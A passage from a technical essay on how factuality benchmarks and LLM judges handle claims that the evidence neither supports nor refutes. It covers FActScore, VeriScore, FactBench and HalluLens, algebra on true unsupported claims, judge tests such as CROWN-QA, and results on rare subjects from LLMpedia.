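Later work kept the merged label. The data behind *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version of VeriScore, contain only supported and unsupported claims, so users cannot recover the third label from its output. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5 but still divides supported claims by all claims, so the stronger judge does not restore the distinction. Saeed and Razniewski credit VeriScore with the three labels they adopted. VeriScore does define those labels, but its scores merge two of them.

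Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, labelled claims supported, unsupported or undecidable, and used these labels in one score but not in another. "Unsupported" here means that the evidence shows the claim to be wrong. To find prompts that make models hallucinate, they added the number of unsupported claims to half the number of undecidable ones and divided by the square root of the total number of claims. The weight of one half came from a hand check of 570 undecidable claims, 57% of which were factual, so counting each as half an error is close to the expected number of errors.

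To rank models, however, they went back to dividing supported claims by all claims, which treats every undecidable claim as a full error. This lowered the score of Llama 3.1 405B, which had the highest share of undecidable claims. It scored below Llama 3.1 70B at all three levels of prompt difficulty, although the evidence contradicted a smaller share of its claims. The hallucination score put the larger model very slightly ahead at the middle level, so the order of the two depends on the formula.

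Many of the larger model's undecidable claims were partly opinions. It described a guide to the Debian operating system as "a solid foundation" for understanding the basics, while the smaller model called the same book a guidebook. The larger model lost points partly because it used evaluative words like "solid", which no search can verify.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) chose to count unverifiable claims as hallucinations in *HalluLens*. They define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the prompt or with the model's training data, whether or not it is true. Since they cannot search all the training data, they check long answers against Wikipedia. If a model repeats a true fact that it learned from a book and Wikipedia omits that fact, the check will count it as a hallucination, even though it isn't one by their definition.

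To measure how often this might happen, annotators checked 500 claims. They first judged each claim using five passages the software had retrieved. If those passages did not settle the claim, they searched Wikipedia themselves. They could not verify 5% of the claims anywhere in Wikipedia. In 15.4% of cases, the evidence was in Wikipedia but the software had failed to retrieve it, as happened with the claim that human hair is made of keratin. The software's final verdict agreed with the annotators' on 76.8% of claims.

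Retrieval was thus a bigger problem than coverage in this test. But the 5% figure comes from favourable conditions, because Bang and colleagues generated the prompts from Wikipedia articles marked as good quality and left out the least central ones to avoid obscure subjects. The figure also does not show how many of the unverifiable claims were true.

| Scheme | What the score grades | How the score treats claims that the source leaves open |
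|---|---|---|
| FEVER | The checker | As a separate correct answer |
| FActScore | The text | As failures |
| VeriScore | The text | As failures, after merging two labels |
| FactBench, choosing prompts | The text | As half an error each |
| FactBench, ranking models | The text | As failures |
| HalluLens | The text | As hallucinations |

Other conventions are more lenient. In *NewsBench* (2026), which tests AI answers about the news, raters reserve "false" for clear contradictions and mark everything else "true", including ambiguous claims. *Nomad* (2026) scores research reports by checking each claim against the sources it cites. A claim earns a quarter of a point if the software cannot retrieve any of the cited text, on the grounds that a missing source is not a contradiction. If the text is available but does not support the claim, the claim earns nothing, even if the text does not contradict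 it.

### One biography, three scores

Suppose a model writes ten claims about a potter. The potter's Wikipedia page confirms six, including the birthplace and the art college, and contradicts one, the year of birth. It doesn't cover the other three, which concern a regional craft prize, a manual on glazes and ten years of evening teaching.

The supported share is 6/10, or 60%. Another common score, precision among settled claims, leaves out the insufficient ones. If $n_s$ is the number of supported claims and $n_r$ the number refuted, it is

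$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_r}$$

For the potter, this gives 6/7, or 86%. An evaluator can also report all three shares, which are 60% supported, 10% refuted and 30% insufficient.

Nine of the ten claims are true if the prize, the manual and the teaching are real, but only six are if the model invented them. The scores are the same in both cases, because the page doesn't mention any of the three. If the labels are correct, the true accuracy is between the supported share and 100% minus the refuted share, which here means between 60% and 90%. Readers can work out both limits from the three shares, but not from either single score. The 86% estimates accuracy only if the unsettled claims are true as often as the settled ones.

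The choice makes as much difference with real claims. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, took 1,913 Japanese claims from models' answers and had annotators check them against pages from preselected websites. The annotators labelled 929 claims as supported, 250 as refuted and 559 as having insufficient evidence. The remaining 175 were opinions or other statements that can't be judged true or false. The table omits these 175 and compares the rest with the 320 claims that Song and colleagues labelled by hand.

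| Score | Song and colleagues | Niwa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Supported share | 55% | 53% |
| Precision among settled claims | 95% | 79% |
| Share not refuted | 97% | 86% |

The bottom row follows the convention of *NewsBench*. Depending on the formula, the same 320 claims score 55% or 97%.

The two sets look almost equally accurate when measured by their share of supported claims. Yet the evidence contradicted 31% of the unsupported Japanese claims and only 6% of those in the other set, a difference that a score with two labels does not show. The choice of questions probably explains it. Niwa and colleagues used questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, and ministries and newspapers have more reason to correct a popular rumour than an ordinary mistake.

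### How many unsupported claims are true

A little algebra shows what "unsupported" implies about a claim. Let $p$ be the model's true accuracy, the share of its claims that are true. As in the calculation for two sources, the confirmation rate $c$ is the share of true claims that the checker confirms, and the false acceptance rate $f$ is the share of false claims that it accepts.

Supported claims come from two groups. True claims that the checker confirms make up $pc$ of the total, and false claims that it accepts make up $(1-p)f$. The supported share is therefore

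$$s = pc + (1-p)f$$

The unsupported claims also come from two groups. True claims that the checker fails to confirm make up $p(1-c)$ of the total, and false claims that it rejects make up $(1-p)(1-f)$. The share of unsupported claims that are true is

$$t = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose the checker confirms 90% of true claims and never accepts a false one. A model writes 1,000 claims, of which 580 are true and 420 false. The checker confirms 522 of the true claims and labels the other 58 unsupported, along with all 420 false ones. About 12% of the claims labeled unsupported are therefore true.

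Now suppose a better model has an accuracy of 97%. Of its 1,000 claims, 970 are true and 30 are false. The checker confirms 873 and labels 127 unsupported, of which 97 are true. The share of unsupported claims that are true has risen to 76%, although the source and the checker have not changed. The model makes far fewer errors, so omissions in the source now account for most of the claims labeled unsupported.

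The table gives $t$ for several combinations, all with $f = 0$.

| True accuracy of the model | Checker confirms 99% of true claims | Confirms 90% | Confirms 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 1% | 12% | 36% |
| 80% | 4% | 29% | 62% |
| 90% | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| 97% | 24% | 76% | 93% |

With a confirmation rate of 90%, most unsupported claims are true once the model's accuracy passes about 91%. If the checker also accepts some false claims, the share of unsupported claims that are true rises slightly, because the accepted claims no longer count as unsupported. For example, if it accepts 10% of false claims, $t$ for the better model rises from 76% to 78%.

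These figures assume that the confirmation rate stays the same as models improve. The rate may fall if better models add true details that Wikipedia lacks, and $t$ would then rise faster. If better models instead keep to well-documented facts, $t$ would rise more slowly.

The formula also helps to interpret a check by Min and colleagues, who took 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about rarely mentioned people and searched the whole web for evidence. They found support for three, including one about Hibo Wardere's memoir. Because the sample is small, the true share of such claims with support on the web could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

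Even if exactly 10% of the unsupported claims were true, that would not show that Wikipedia covers such people well. If 58% of all ChatGPT's claims about them were true, the 10% figure would mean that Wikipedia supported 92% of the true claims. If only 20% were true, it would mean that Wikipedia supported 56% of them. When most claims are false, true ones make up a small share of the unsupported claims even if the source is poor. A more accurate model writing about the same people would have a larger share of true claims among its unsupported ones.

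Results from Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also support this. When they checked undecidable claims by hand, 68% of GPT-4o's were factual, compared with 51% and 52% for the two Llama models. GPT-4o was also the most accurate of the four models by their main score. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and that score counts undecidable claims as errors. Still, a fixed half credit for each undecidable claim seems too harsh on GPT-4o and about right for the Llama models.

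### The case for counting silence as failure

A strict score rewards claims that a reader can check. Someone who looks up the imaginary potter and finds no mention of the craft prize cannot tell whether the model remembered it or made it up. The publisher of a reference work or a medical leaflet might reasonably want to leave the prize out in either case. The supported share measures how much of the text the publisher could back with the chosen source.

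Strict scoring also catches made-up claims that no source will ever contradict. In one part of HalluLens, Bang and colleagues combined parts of real names to name nonexistent animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, then asked models about them. One was an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*. The share of cases in which a model answered as if the thing existed ranged from 11% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95% for a small Mistral model.

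No encyclopedia has a sentence denying claims about the diet or habitat of *Penapis lusitanica*, an invented species. A checker with three labels would mark nearly every such claim "insufficient" and almost none "refuted". The closed-world assumption, which treats unsupported claims as false, gives the right answer here because the researchers made up the names and could check them against a fixed list of real ones.

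Invented details about real but obscure people are almost as hard to contradict. A page that gives someone's correct birthplace refutes any other, because a person has only one. But people can have several jobs, citizenships and awards, so a page that lists two awards does not rule out a third. By the standard that Thorne and colleagues applied to Shakira, a claim about an invented award would normally be labelled insufficient, not refuted.

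A low share of refuted claims is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. The 1.2% that Saeed and Razniewski found would result if 1.2% of the claims were false and Wikipedia contradicted all of them, or if 12% were false and Wikipedia contradicted a tenth of them.

Precision among settled claims makes this problem worse, because it leaves out the unsettled claims. If a biography contains one supported claim and nine invented prizes that the sources neither support nor refute, its precision is 100%, although its supported share is 10%, which is much closer to the truth. A developer who trained a model to maximise this precision could end up rewarding inventions too obscure for anyone to refute.

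Strict scoring was also a fair approximation for weaker models. In the first example above, accuracy was 58% and the confirmation rate was 90%, so 88% of the unsupported claims were false. Counting all of them as errors gave an estimated accuracy of 52%, only six points too low. With the better model, the estimate is 87% instead of 97%, which implies more than four times as many errors as the model made.

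### The case for a third label

A separate label for refuted claims is most useful when the model is accurate. If the source contradicts half of the better model's 30 false claims, the 127 unsupported claims split into 15 refuted claims, all false, and 112 with insufficient evidence, 97 of them true. A developer can study the 15 as definite errors and look for better evidence on the rest. The strict scheme would mix those 15 with the 97 true claims.

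The two labels also call for different treatment when new evidence appears. Niwa and colleagues had three people judge each claim, and when one found evidence and another did not, they based the label on the evidence found. This rule makes sense because a person can search and still miss evidence that exists. A claim labelled insufficient can become supported as soon as someone finds the right page, but to overturn a refuted label, someone must show that the contradicting evidence is wrong or does not apply.

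Saeed and Razniewski report all three shares alongside precision among settled claims, so readers can see how many claims the precision figure leaves out. But they call the supported share "True" and the refuted share "False". A reader who sees a "True" rate of 68.4% could easily conclude that the other 31.6% of claims are false, which is the mistake the third label is meant to prevent. The names "Supported" and "Refuted" would make that mistake less likely.

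The shares still do not show how many of the claims with insufficient evidence are true, or why the evidence was insufficient. Song and colleagues looked at 15 claims that all three annotators had found inconclusive. Some were too vague to check, such as one that mentioned a 2019 review of sex differences in the effects of nicotine without identifying it. For others, the search results left out part of the claim or did not confirm the connection between its parts.

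A larger source might settle claims of the second kind, but the vague ones need rewriting. Opinions, such as the one about the Debian guide, need neither, and Niwa and colleagues keep them out of the insufficient group by giving them a separate label. Evaluators who do the same can measure more accurately what the source lacks, provided the judge applies the labels correctly. A judge that marks claims as refuted because the source doesn't mention them is still making the closed-world assumption, even with three labels to choose from.

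## Testing whether the judge can tell silence from contradiction

A judge that treats silence as contradiction counts a gap in the source as an error by the model. It can also answer "insufficient" when the evidence settles the claim, which makes the source look less complete than it is.

### When silence is evidence

Sometimes an omission really does refute a claim. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, define when. Let $S(q)$ be everything the question asks about and $S(E)$ everything the evidence sets out to cover. If nothing in the evidence supports the claim, the answer "no" is sound only when the evidence is complete for $S(E)$ and

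$$S(q) \subseteq S(E)$$

The source must be complete for exactly the question asked. Suppose someone asks whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and their list of titles doesn't contain the phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is the official index of the main track, the answer is unknown, because such a paper could be in another track. The answer is also unknown if the list is the top 20 results of a keyword search.

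Few of the texts that factuality checkers use meet this condition. Search results almost never do, and a short biography doesn't list every job, award or donation. Even a complete page becomes incomplete once the retriever cuts it down to five passages.

The claim that Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* is a borderline case. In the FActScore study, Min and colleagues called such errors "page-level contradictions", although no sentence on either page denies that Faye was in the film. Under the strict condition, the claim is insufficient unless one of the pages has a full filmography or cast list. The earlier formula for the true share of unsupported claims shows how strongly the omission still suggests that the claim is false, when $c$ refers to a single type of fact. Suppose half of a model's claims of each type are true. If film pages confirm 95% of true roles, about 5% of the unconfirmed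 roles are true. If biographies confirm 10% of true donations, 47% of the unconfirmed donations are true.

A judge can't make this estimate from a handful of passages. Saeed and Razniewski therefore forbid their judge to count a claim as refuted just because the passages don't mention it. That is a sensible default for encyclopedia pages, but with a complete official list, the judge would label real errors "insufficient" instead of refuted.

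### Changing only the completeness

Min, Edemacu and colleagues built CROWN-QA to test whether models can make the distinction. Its main part has 2,500 pairs of invented examples about student records, grant rules, drug warnings, legal rules and conference proceedings. Both examples in a pair contain the same question and the same facts, none of which supports a "yes". In one example, the evidence covers the whole question, so the correct answer is "no". In the other, the evidence is incomplete or covers the wrong scope, so the correct answer is "unknown".

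In one pair of examples, the question is whether a fictional conference, MLConf 2025, published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both examples list the same three titles, but the list is labelled the "master index" of the proceedings in one and the "highlights digest" in the other.

The researchers call a wrong "no" over-closure and a wrong "unknown" under-closure. They also count the pairs in which a model gets both answers right, because a model that always gives the same answer would be right half the time without reading the evidence.

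Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B wrongly answered "no" when the evidence was incomplete in 37%, 41% and 76% of cases, respectively, using a plain prompt that named the two labels but gave no rule for choosing between them. They got both answers right in 43%, 48% and 23% of pairs.

Errors at this rate would badly distort a factuality score. In the earlier example of an accurate model, the source contradicted 15 claims and left 112 open, 97 of them true. A judge that marked open claims as refuted as often as Qwen did would mislabel about 41 of them, in addition to correctly marking the 15 contradicted claims as refuted. About 36 of the 41 mislabeled claims would be true.

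The researchers then changed the prompt. One version explained the completeness rule. Others added an instruction to reason step by step, to answer "unknown" when in doubt, or to review a first answer in a second call. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of incomplete cases wrongly answered "no", and the second is the percentage of complete cases wrongly answered "unknown".

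| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37 / 22 | 41 / 12 | 76 / 1 |
| Rule | 27 / 13 | 13 / 20 | 45 / 5 |
| Rule, step by step | 28 / 4 | 12 / 8 | 25 / 5 |
| Rule, "unknown" when in doubt | 13 / 31 | 12 / 22 | 31 / 7 |
| Rule, self-check | 9 / 42 | 17 / 13 | 52 / 2 |

The rule improved all three models overall, and step-by-step reasoning improved them further, to between 68% and 80% of pairs fully correct. Self-checking was less reliable. It led Qwen to answer "unknown" to 42% of the questions it could have settled, and Gemma to draw more wrong conclusions than before.

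These averages combine easy pairs with much harder ones. When the text stated whether a list was complete, the models got 95% to 100% of pairs right with the rule and step-by-step reasoning. When only the type of source indicated this, as with "master index" and "highlights digest", they got 6% to 15% right. They usually recognised the complete sources but also treated an "activity feed" or a "briefing summary" as complete. Factuality judges mostly face the harder kind, since a Wikipedia page or search result rarely states how much it leaves out.

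When the researchers asked the models to describe what the evidence covered before deciding, errors most often first appeared in that description. An evaluator who knows how complete a source is should therefore tell the judge.

The correct answers in these pairs come from the recipe that generated them, not from human readers, and people could reasonably disagree about what an "update bulletin" leaves out. The researchers therefore ran a second test on real conference proceedings and drug labels. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Haiku correctly answered "no" for every complete pair of proceedings, and "unknown" in 98% of cases where one of the two volumes was missing. But when given only a selection of titles from both volumes, Haiku answered "unknown" 28% of the time, Gemma 3% and Qwen 67%. With the rule but no step-by-step reasoning, Qwen answered "unknown" to every question about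 proceedings, including those it had enough information to answer.

All three models are small, so the results do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. The results are still relevant because evaluators who check thousands of claims often use small judges, as Braslavski and colleagues did.

### Artificial items and real ones

A judge can also do well on a test of insufficient evidence without having learned to recognise it. Test designers can pair a supported or refuted claim with the sentence that settles it. A claim with insufficient evidence has no such sentence, so they must supply something else, such as a note that there is no evidence, a passage on another topic, or a related passage that does not settle the claim.

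Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, measured how much this choice matters. They used SciFact, a set of scientific claims that people had checked against research paper abstracts. They trained three small language models to label claims, varying only the evidence attached to claims labelled "insufficient". They scored each model's use of that label with F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

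In all 15 training runs, models trained with a fixed "no evidence" note scored 1.000 on new items of the same kind and 0.000 on related passages that didn't contain enough evidence. Two people confirmed that the passages in a further 54 test items were related but insufficient. One model trained on the fixed note recognised none of these and labelled most of the claims supported. The same model trained on unrelated passages recognised 22% and labelled 57% supported, apparently because it had learned to detect a change of topic rather than missing evidence.

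Most factuality judges are larger models that follow a prompt, with no special training for the task. Qwen2.5-7B, used this way, recognised 96% of the same 54 items, partly because it overused the label, applying it to 45% of claims in the wider test when only about 34% deserved it. It recognised 1% after training on the fixed note, and 86% after training on all five kinds of insufficient evidence in the study, which also stopped it overusing the label. Training a judge on easy items can therefore make it worse at the real task while its test score rises to 100%.

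Testing the judge with related passages is realistic, because a retriever chooses passages that resemble the claim. But software alone can't produce reliable test items of this kind. When people checked 250 candidates, they found about 11% were supported, refuted, ambiguous or otherwise unusable.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, found a similar pattern in a complete fact-checking system with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge. Their test included 65 claims from FEVER and its harder successor, FEVER 2.0, that annotators had labelled "not enough information". The system first searched a small collection containing only the annotators' evidence for all the claims. For 39 of the 65, the collection held nothing on the subject, and the system labelled 38 of them correctly. For the other 26, the collection held sentences about a closely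 related claim, and the system labelled only 11 of them correctly.

When the system searched all of Wikipedia instead, it labelled 14 of the 65 correctly, down from 49. Nearly all the answers marked wrong were "supported" or "refuted". The researchers did not check whether Wikipedia contained evidence that the annotators had missed, so some of these answers may be right. Even so, the system's score on the small collection was a poor guide to how it would do with a realistic source.

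### Missing evidence or a missed verdict

The same study also shows how often a verdict of "insufficient" has a cause other than the source. To the FEVER claims, Pavlíček and colleagues added 100 from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated, for a total of 293. For each claim that had evidence, they traced that evidence from the collection to the final verdict.

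With the small collections, the system wrongly labelled 34 supported or refuted claims as insufficient. The judge had received all the annotated evidence for 33 of them, so an evaluator who treated these labels as signs of coverage gaps would almost always have been wrong.

In 15 of the 33 cases, the judge gave no definite verdict. In the other 18, it did, but software rules replaced the verdict with "insufficient". One rule required at least one passage that the judge had marked as agreeing with its verdict. For a claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions, the judge found the right passage and reasoned that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict, so the rule changed it to "insufficient". Another rule gave extra scrutiny to claims about what someone had said. It was wrongly applied to "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb.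 On the AVeriTeC claims, the rules lowered the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65.

Some of the judge's decisions not to label a claim refuted are defensible. One passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, and the annotators labelled the claim that it was a horror film refuted. The judge did not, and a film can belong to both genres.

The next table shows where the annotated evidence was lost when the system gave a wrong answer on a claim that had evidence. The full sources were all of Wikipedia for the FEVER claims and archived web pages for the AVeriTeC claims.

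| Last point the evidence reached | Small collections | Full sources |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the source | 0 | 37 |
| In the source but not retrieved | 0 | 28 |
| Retrieved but not passed to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| In front of the judge, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Software failure | 4 | 2 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

With the full sources, the evidence was missing from the source in 41% of the errors, and the system failed to retrieve it in another 31%. These figures are approximate. All 37 cases of missing evidence were AVeriTeC claims for which the archive lacked at least one page that the annotators had cited, but another page might have contained the same information. AVeriTeC evidence also counted as reaching the judge if any passage from each cited page did, even if it was the wrong passage.

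Larger judges did not solve the problem. When ten models judged the same prepared evidence, they labelled it insufficient for between 17 and 82 of 215 supported or refuted claims. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had the lowest count, 17, while a Qwen model more than ten times its size had 28. The researchers did not check whether the evidence in this comparison was sufficient, so some of those labels may be correct.

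Fact-checking systems in a public competition had the opposite problem and hardly ever correctly labelled claims that lacked enough evidence. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, report results for seven systems on 1,000 new claims. On a scale from 0 to 1, the systems averaged 0.28 on refuted claims, 0.22 on supported claims and 0.03 on claims without enough evidence, where none scored above 0.1.

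The scoring method explains part of this. A correct verdict counted only if the system's evidence also covered enough of the annotators' evidence, which lowered every score. Only 4.2% of the claims were labelled "not enough evidence", so teams lost little by ignoring that label, and some never used it.

In a smaller check that avoids these problems, people read the evidence that the systems had retrieved and chose a label themselves. When they chose "not enough evidence", the systems had given the same label in only 24% of cases, "refuted" in 41% and "supported" in 30%. The check covered only about 200 judgements, but it suggests that the systems often gave definite verdicts on evidence that people found inconclusive.

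Newer models have not clearly improved on this. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition on claims that combine text and images. A system using Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.57 on refuted claims and 0.05 on claims with not enough evidence, while one using GPT-5.1 scored 0.34 and 0.14. The organisers' simple baseline came last overall but scored highest on claims with not enough evidence, at 0.19. There were only about 21 of these claims, too few to rank the systems.

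Adding judges may not help. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), language models often chose a side when the evidence was mixed, even though their instructions let them report a conflict. Taking a majority vote of three models made the problem worse, possibly because the models shared a bias.

### A short test for a judge

Evaluators can test a judge by giving it claims with known evidence and changing only that evidence. About 50 claims from the texts they plan to score are enough for an initial test. For the last two rows of the table, they need claims they can settle with a list, such as who won a prize or appeared in a film.

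| Evidence given to the judge | Correct label |
|---|---|
| A passage that states the claim | Supported |
| A passage that contradicts the claim | Refuted |
| Related passages that leave the claim open | Insufficient |
| Passages chosen for other claims | Insufficient |
| A complete list without the claimed item | Refuted |
| The same list, described as a selection | Insufficient |

The evaluator should take the related passages from their own retriever and remove any that support or contradict the claim. Two people should then confirm that the remaining passages do neither. To create contradictions, the evaluator can change one detail of a supported claim, such as a year.

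Giving the judge passages chosen for other claims shows whether it relies on something besides the evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports such a test on 300 claims. A 9-billion-parameter judge still gave a definite verdict on 43 of them, and a 27-billion-parameter judge on 21. In 33 of the 43 cases, the smaller judge gave the same verdict as it had with the proper evidence, which suggests it used its memory or clues in the claim's wording. Such verdicts may be correct, but they don't show what the source contains.

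The evaluator should report each row separately, because perfect results on unrelated passages could hide a complete failure on related ones if the two were averaged. It also helps to save the judge's own verdict before any software rule changes it, and to run the test twice. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated 293 identical requests, their judge changed its verdict on 20.

A 50-item test can reveal a bad judge, but a judge that makes no mistakes on it could still have an error rate of about 7%. In the earlier example, even a judge that wrongly labeled only 5% of open claims as refuted would add about six wrong labels to the 15 correct ones. Usually few claims are labeled refuted, so the evaluator can check them all by hand and keep the label only where the source contradicts the claim or has a complete list that omits the claimed item.

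## Scoring claims about rare subjects

In most tests that sort subjects by popularity, the share of claims that the sources support falls as the subjects become more obscure, partly because models make more mistakes and partly because the sources confirm fewer of the true claims. Better training can reduce a model's mistakes, but it can't fill gaps in a source such as Wikipedia.

### The fall in ChatGPT's biographies

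Min and colleagues gave each person in their test a frequency value, which was the number of times Wikipedia mentions the person or the number of views of the person's page, whichever was larger. They sorted people by this value into five groups, from under 100 to 100,000 or more. ChatGPT's FActScore was 80% for people in the highest group and 16% for those in the lowest.

The score of PerplexityAI, the chatbot that searches the web, also fell by half. Everyone in the test had a Wikipedia page, so the chatbot could in principle have copied its answers from there. It may have picked up details about the wrong person, or true details that appear on other websites but not on Wikipedia. Either would lower the score.

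The audit described earlier, in which the researchers found web support for three of 30 unsupported claims, allows a rough division of ChatGPT's fall. The claims were about people in the two rarest groups. If 10% of the unsupported claims about the very rarest people were true, ChatGPT's accuracy on them was

$$0.16 + 0.10 \times 0.84 \approx 0.24$$

Accuracy would then have fallen from about 80% to 24%. Real errors would explain 56 points of the measured 64-point drop, and missing evidence the other eight. At 27%, the upper limit for so small a sample, accuracy on the rarest people would be 39%, and real errors would still explain 41 of the 64 points.

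This calculation assumes that the fact-checkers accepted no false claims, and it treats claims irrelevant to the person as unsupported. It also counts a claim as false if nobody has put the evidence online, so 10% is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. Still, only a large error in the calculation would overturn the conclusion that most of the fall in ChatGPT's score in 2023 came from ChatGPT's own mistakes.

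### Why models know less about rare subjects

Language models learn a fact better when their training text repeats it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question in two sets of quiz questions. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, the relevant documents were those that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, rose from 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000.

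People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare questions are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on those with few, which the model mostly got wrong anyway. The link between relevant documents and accuracy therefore seems to be causal.

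Early increases in model size did little to improve accuracy on rare subjects. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, wrote 14,000 questions from Wikidata and ranked them by the page views of their subjects. On the 4,000 least popular, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. Nearly all the improvement from size was on popular subjects. A model with 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on the unpopular questions when it was given a retrieved Wikipedia passage, so Wikipedia often contained answers that the models had not memorised.

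The same work helps explain why errors and coverage gaps are hard to separate. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for each question in five text collections. The ranking of questions by this count in Wikipedia correlated with the rankings in the other four at 0.87 to 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. A fact that is rare in a model's training text is therefore usually rare in Wikipedia too, so either model errors or gaps in Wikipedia would produce a low score on obscure subjects.

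Newer models have stored far more. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the text that precedes it on the page, and as recalled if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, two of which swapped the subject and the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts.

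The remaining difficulty is recall, especially of rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. When it answered without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts and 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Reasoning raised these figures to about 96% and 83%.

So the real decline in accuracy should be smaller today than in 2023, but it still exists. It is less certain how much the decline affects long texts, because a model writing an article can leave out facts it can't recall, while a quiz question forces it to attempt a particular fact. All the facts in this test came from Wikipedia, so the results don't show how accurate models are on subjects that Wikipedia omits.

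### An encyclopedia written from memory

*LLMpedia* is the largest test of rare subjects. Saeed and Razniewski asked GPT-5-mini to write an encyclopedia article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, without search access. The article linked to other subjects, such as Tufts University. Software removed generic terms and duplicates from these links, and the model wrote an article on each remaining subject. Repeating this process produced about a million articles, the most distant of them six links from Bush.

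With this method, the subjects come from the model's own writing. Saeed and Razniewski chose it because a fixed set of questions covers only what its designers thought to ask. The number of links between a subject and Bush roughly indicates how rare the subject is. Wikipedia had a page on 92% of the sampled subjects two links away, but only 51% of those six links away.

GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and judged them against the subject's Wikipedia page. For a second check, software searched 133 listed websites, including other encyclopedias, government sites, scientific journals and news agencies, and passed up to three pages per subject to the judge. The software blocked Wikipedia and its copies. The scoring rules also allowed unlisted addresses ending in .edu, .gov or .org.

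The judge's instructions included worked examples of the rule that a claim is not refuted merely because the evidence does not mention it. In one, the claim is that the Bauhaus influenced a school's curriculum, the evidence contains no mention of such influence, and the correct label is "insufficient". Software also changed a "refuted" verdict to "insufficient" if the judge's explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention", which affected 2.3% of the refuted verdicts.

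The table gives the results for subjects that had a Wikipedia page.

| Links from the starting subject | Articles checked | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 168 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 111 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The supported share fell by 38 points between the first link and the sixth, while the refuted share never exceeded 2%. The first row covers only ten articles, so the fall of almost 29 points between the second link and the sixth is more reliable. The overall shares reported earlier (68.4% supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% insufficient) come from the 567 subjects that had a Wikipedia page in a random sample of 1,000 from the whole collection.

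The other 433 subjects had no Wikipedia page, but the search of selected websites found usable pages for 311 of them. Of the claims about those 311 subjects, 57.6% were supported, 0.6% were refuted and 41.8% had insufficient evidence.

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not make more false claims as it moves away from the starting subject. They argue that the model's knowledge extends beyond the available outside evidence, so the low share of supported claims is "a coverage problem, not a hallucination problem".

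### How reliable the labels are

This conclusion rests on very small refuted shares, so errors by the judge could affect it. An annotator reviewed 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 for each label, and agreed with 29 of the supported verdicts, 27 of the refuted and 31 of the insufficient. The annotator saw each verdict before deciding, which may have encouraged agreement.

Some of the published figures cannot be right. The annotator reportedly agreed with 27 verdicts of "refuted" but gave only 24 claims that label. In a second check, which used web evidence, the reported agreement on ten verdicts of "supported" is 93.3%, an impossible percentage for ten claims.

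Saeed and Razniewski argue that the disagreements largely cancel out, because the annotator counted 37 supported claims instead of 33. But their review used equal numbers of each label, while the labels in the full results are unevenly distributed. The random sample had about 25 insufficient and 57 supported verdicts for every refuted one. If one of the 33 insufficient verdicts in the review should have been "refuted", the same error rate in the full results would add 0.9 percentage points to the refuted share of 1.2%. One such mistake among the 33 supported verdicts would add 2.1 points.

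A few errors that look trivial in the review could therefore double or triple the refuted share. Readers cannot correct the share because the published results omit the annotator's replacement label for each rejected verdict.

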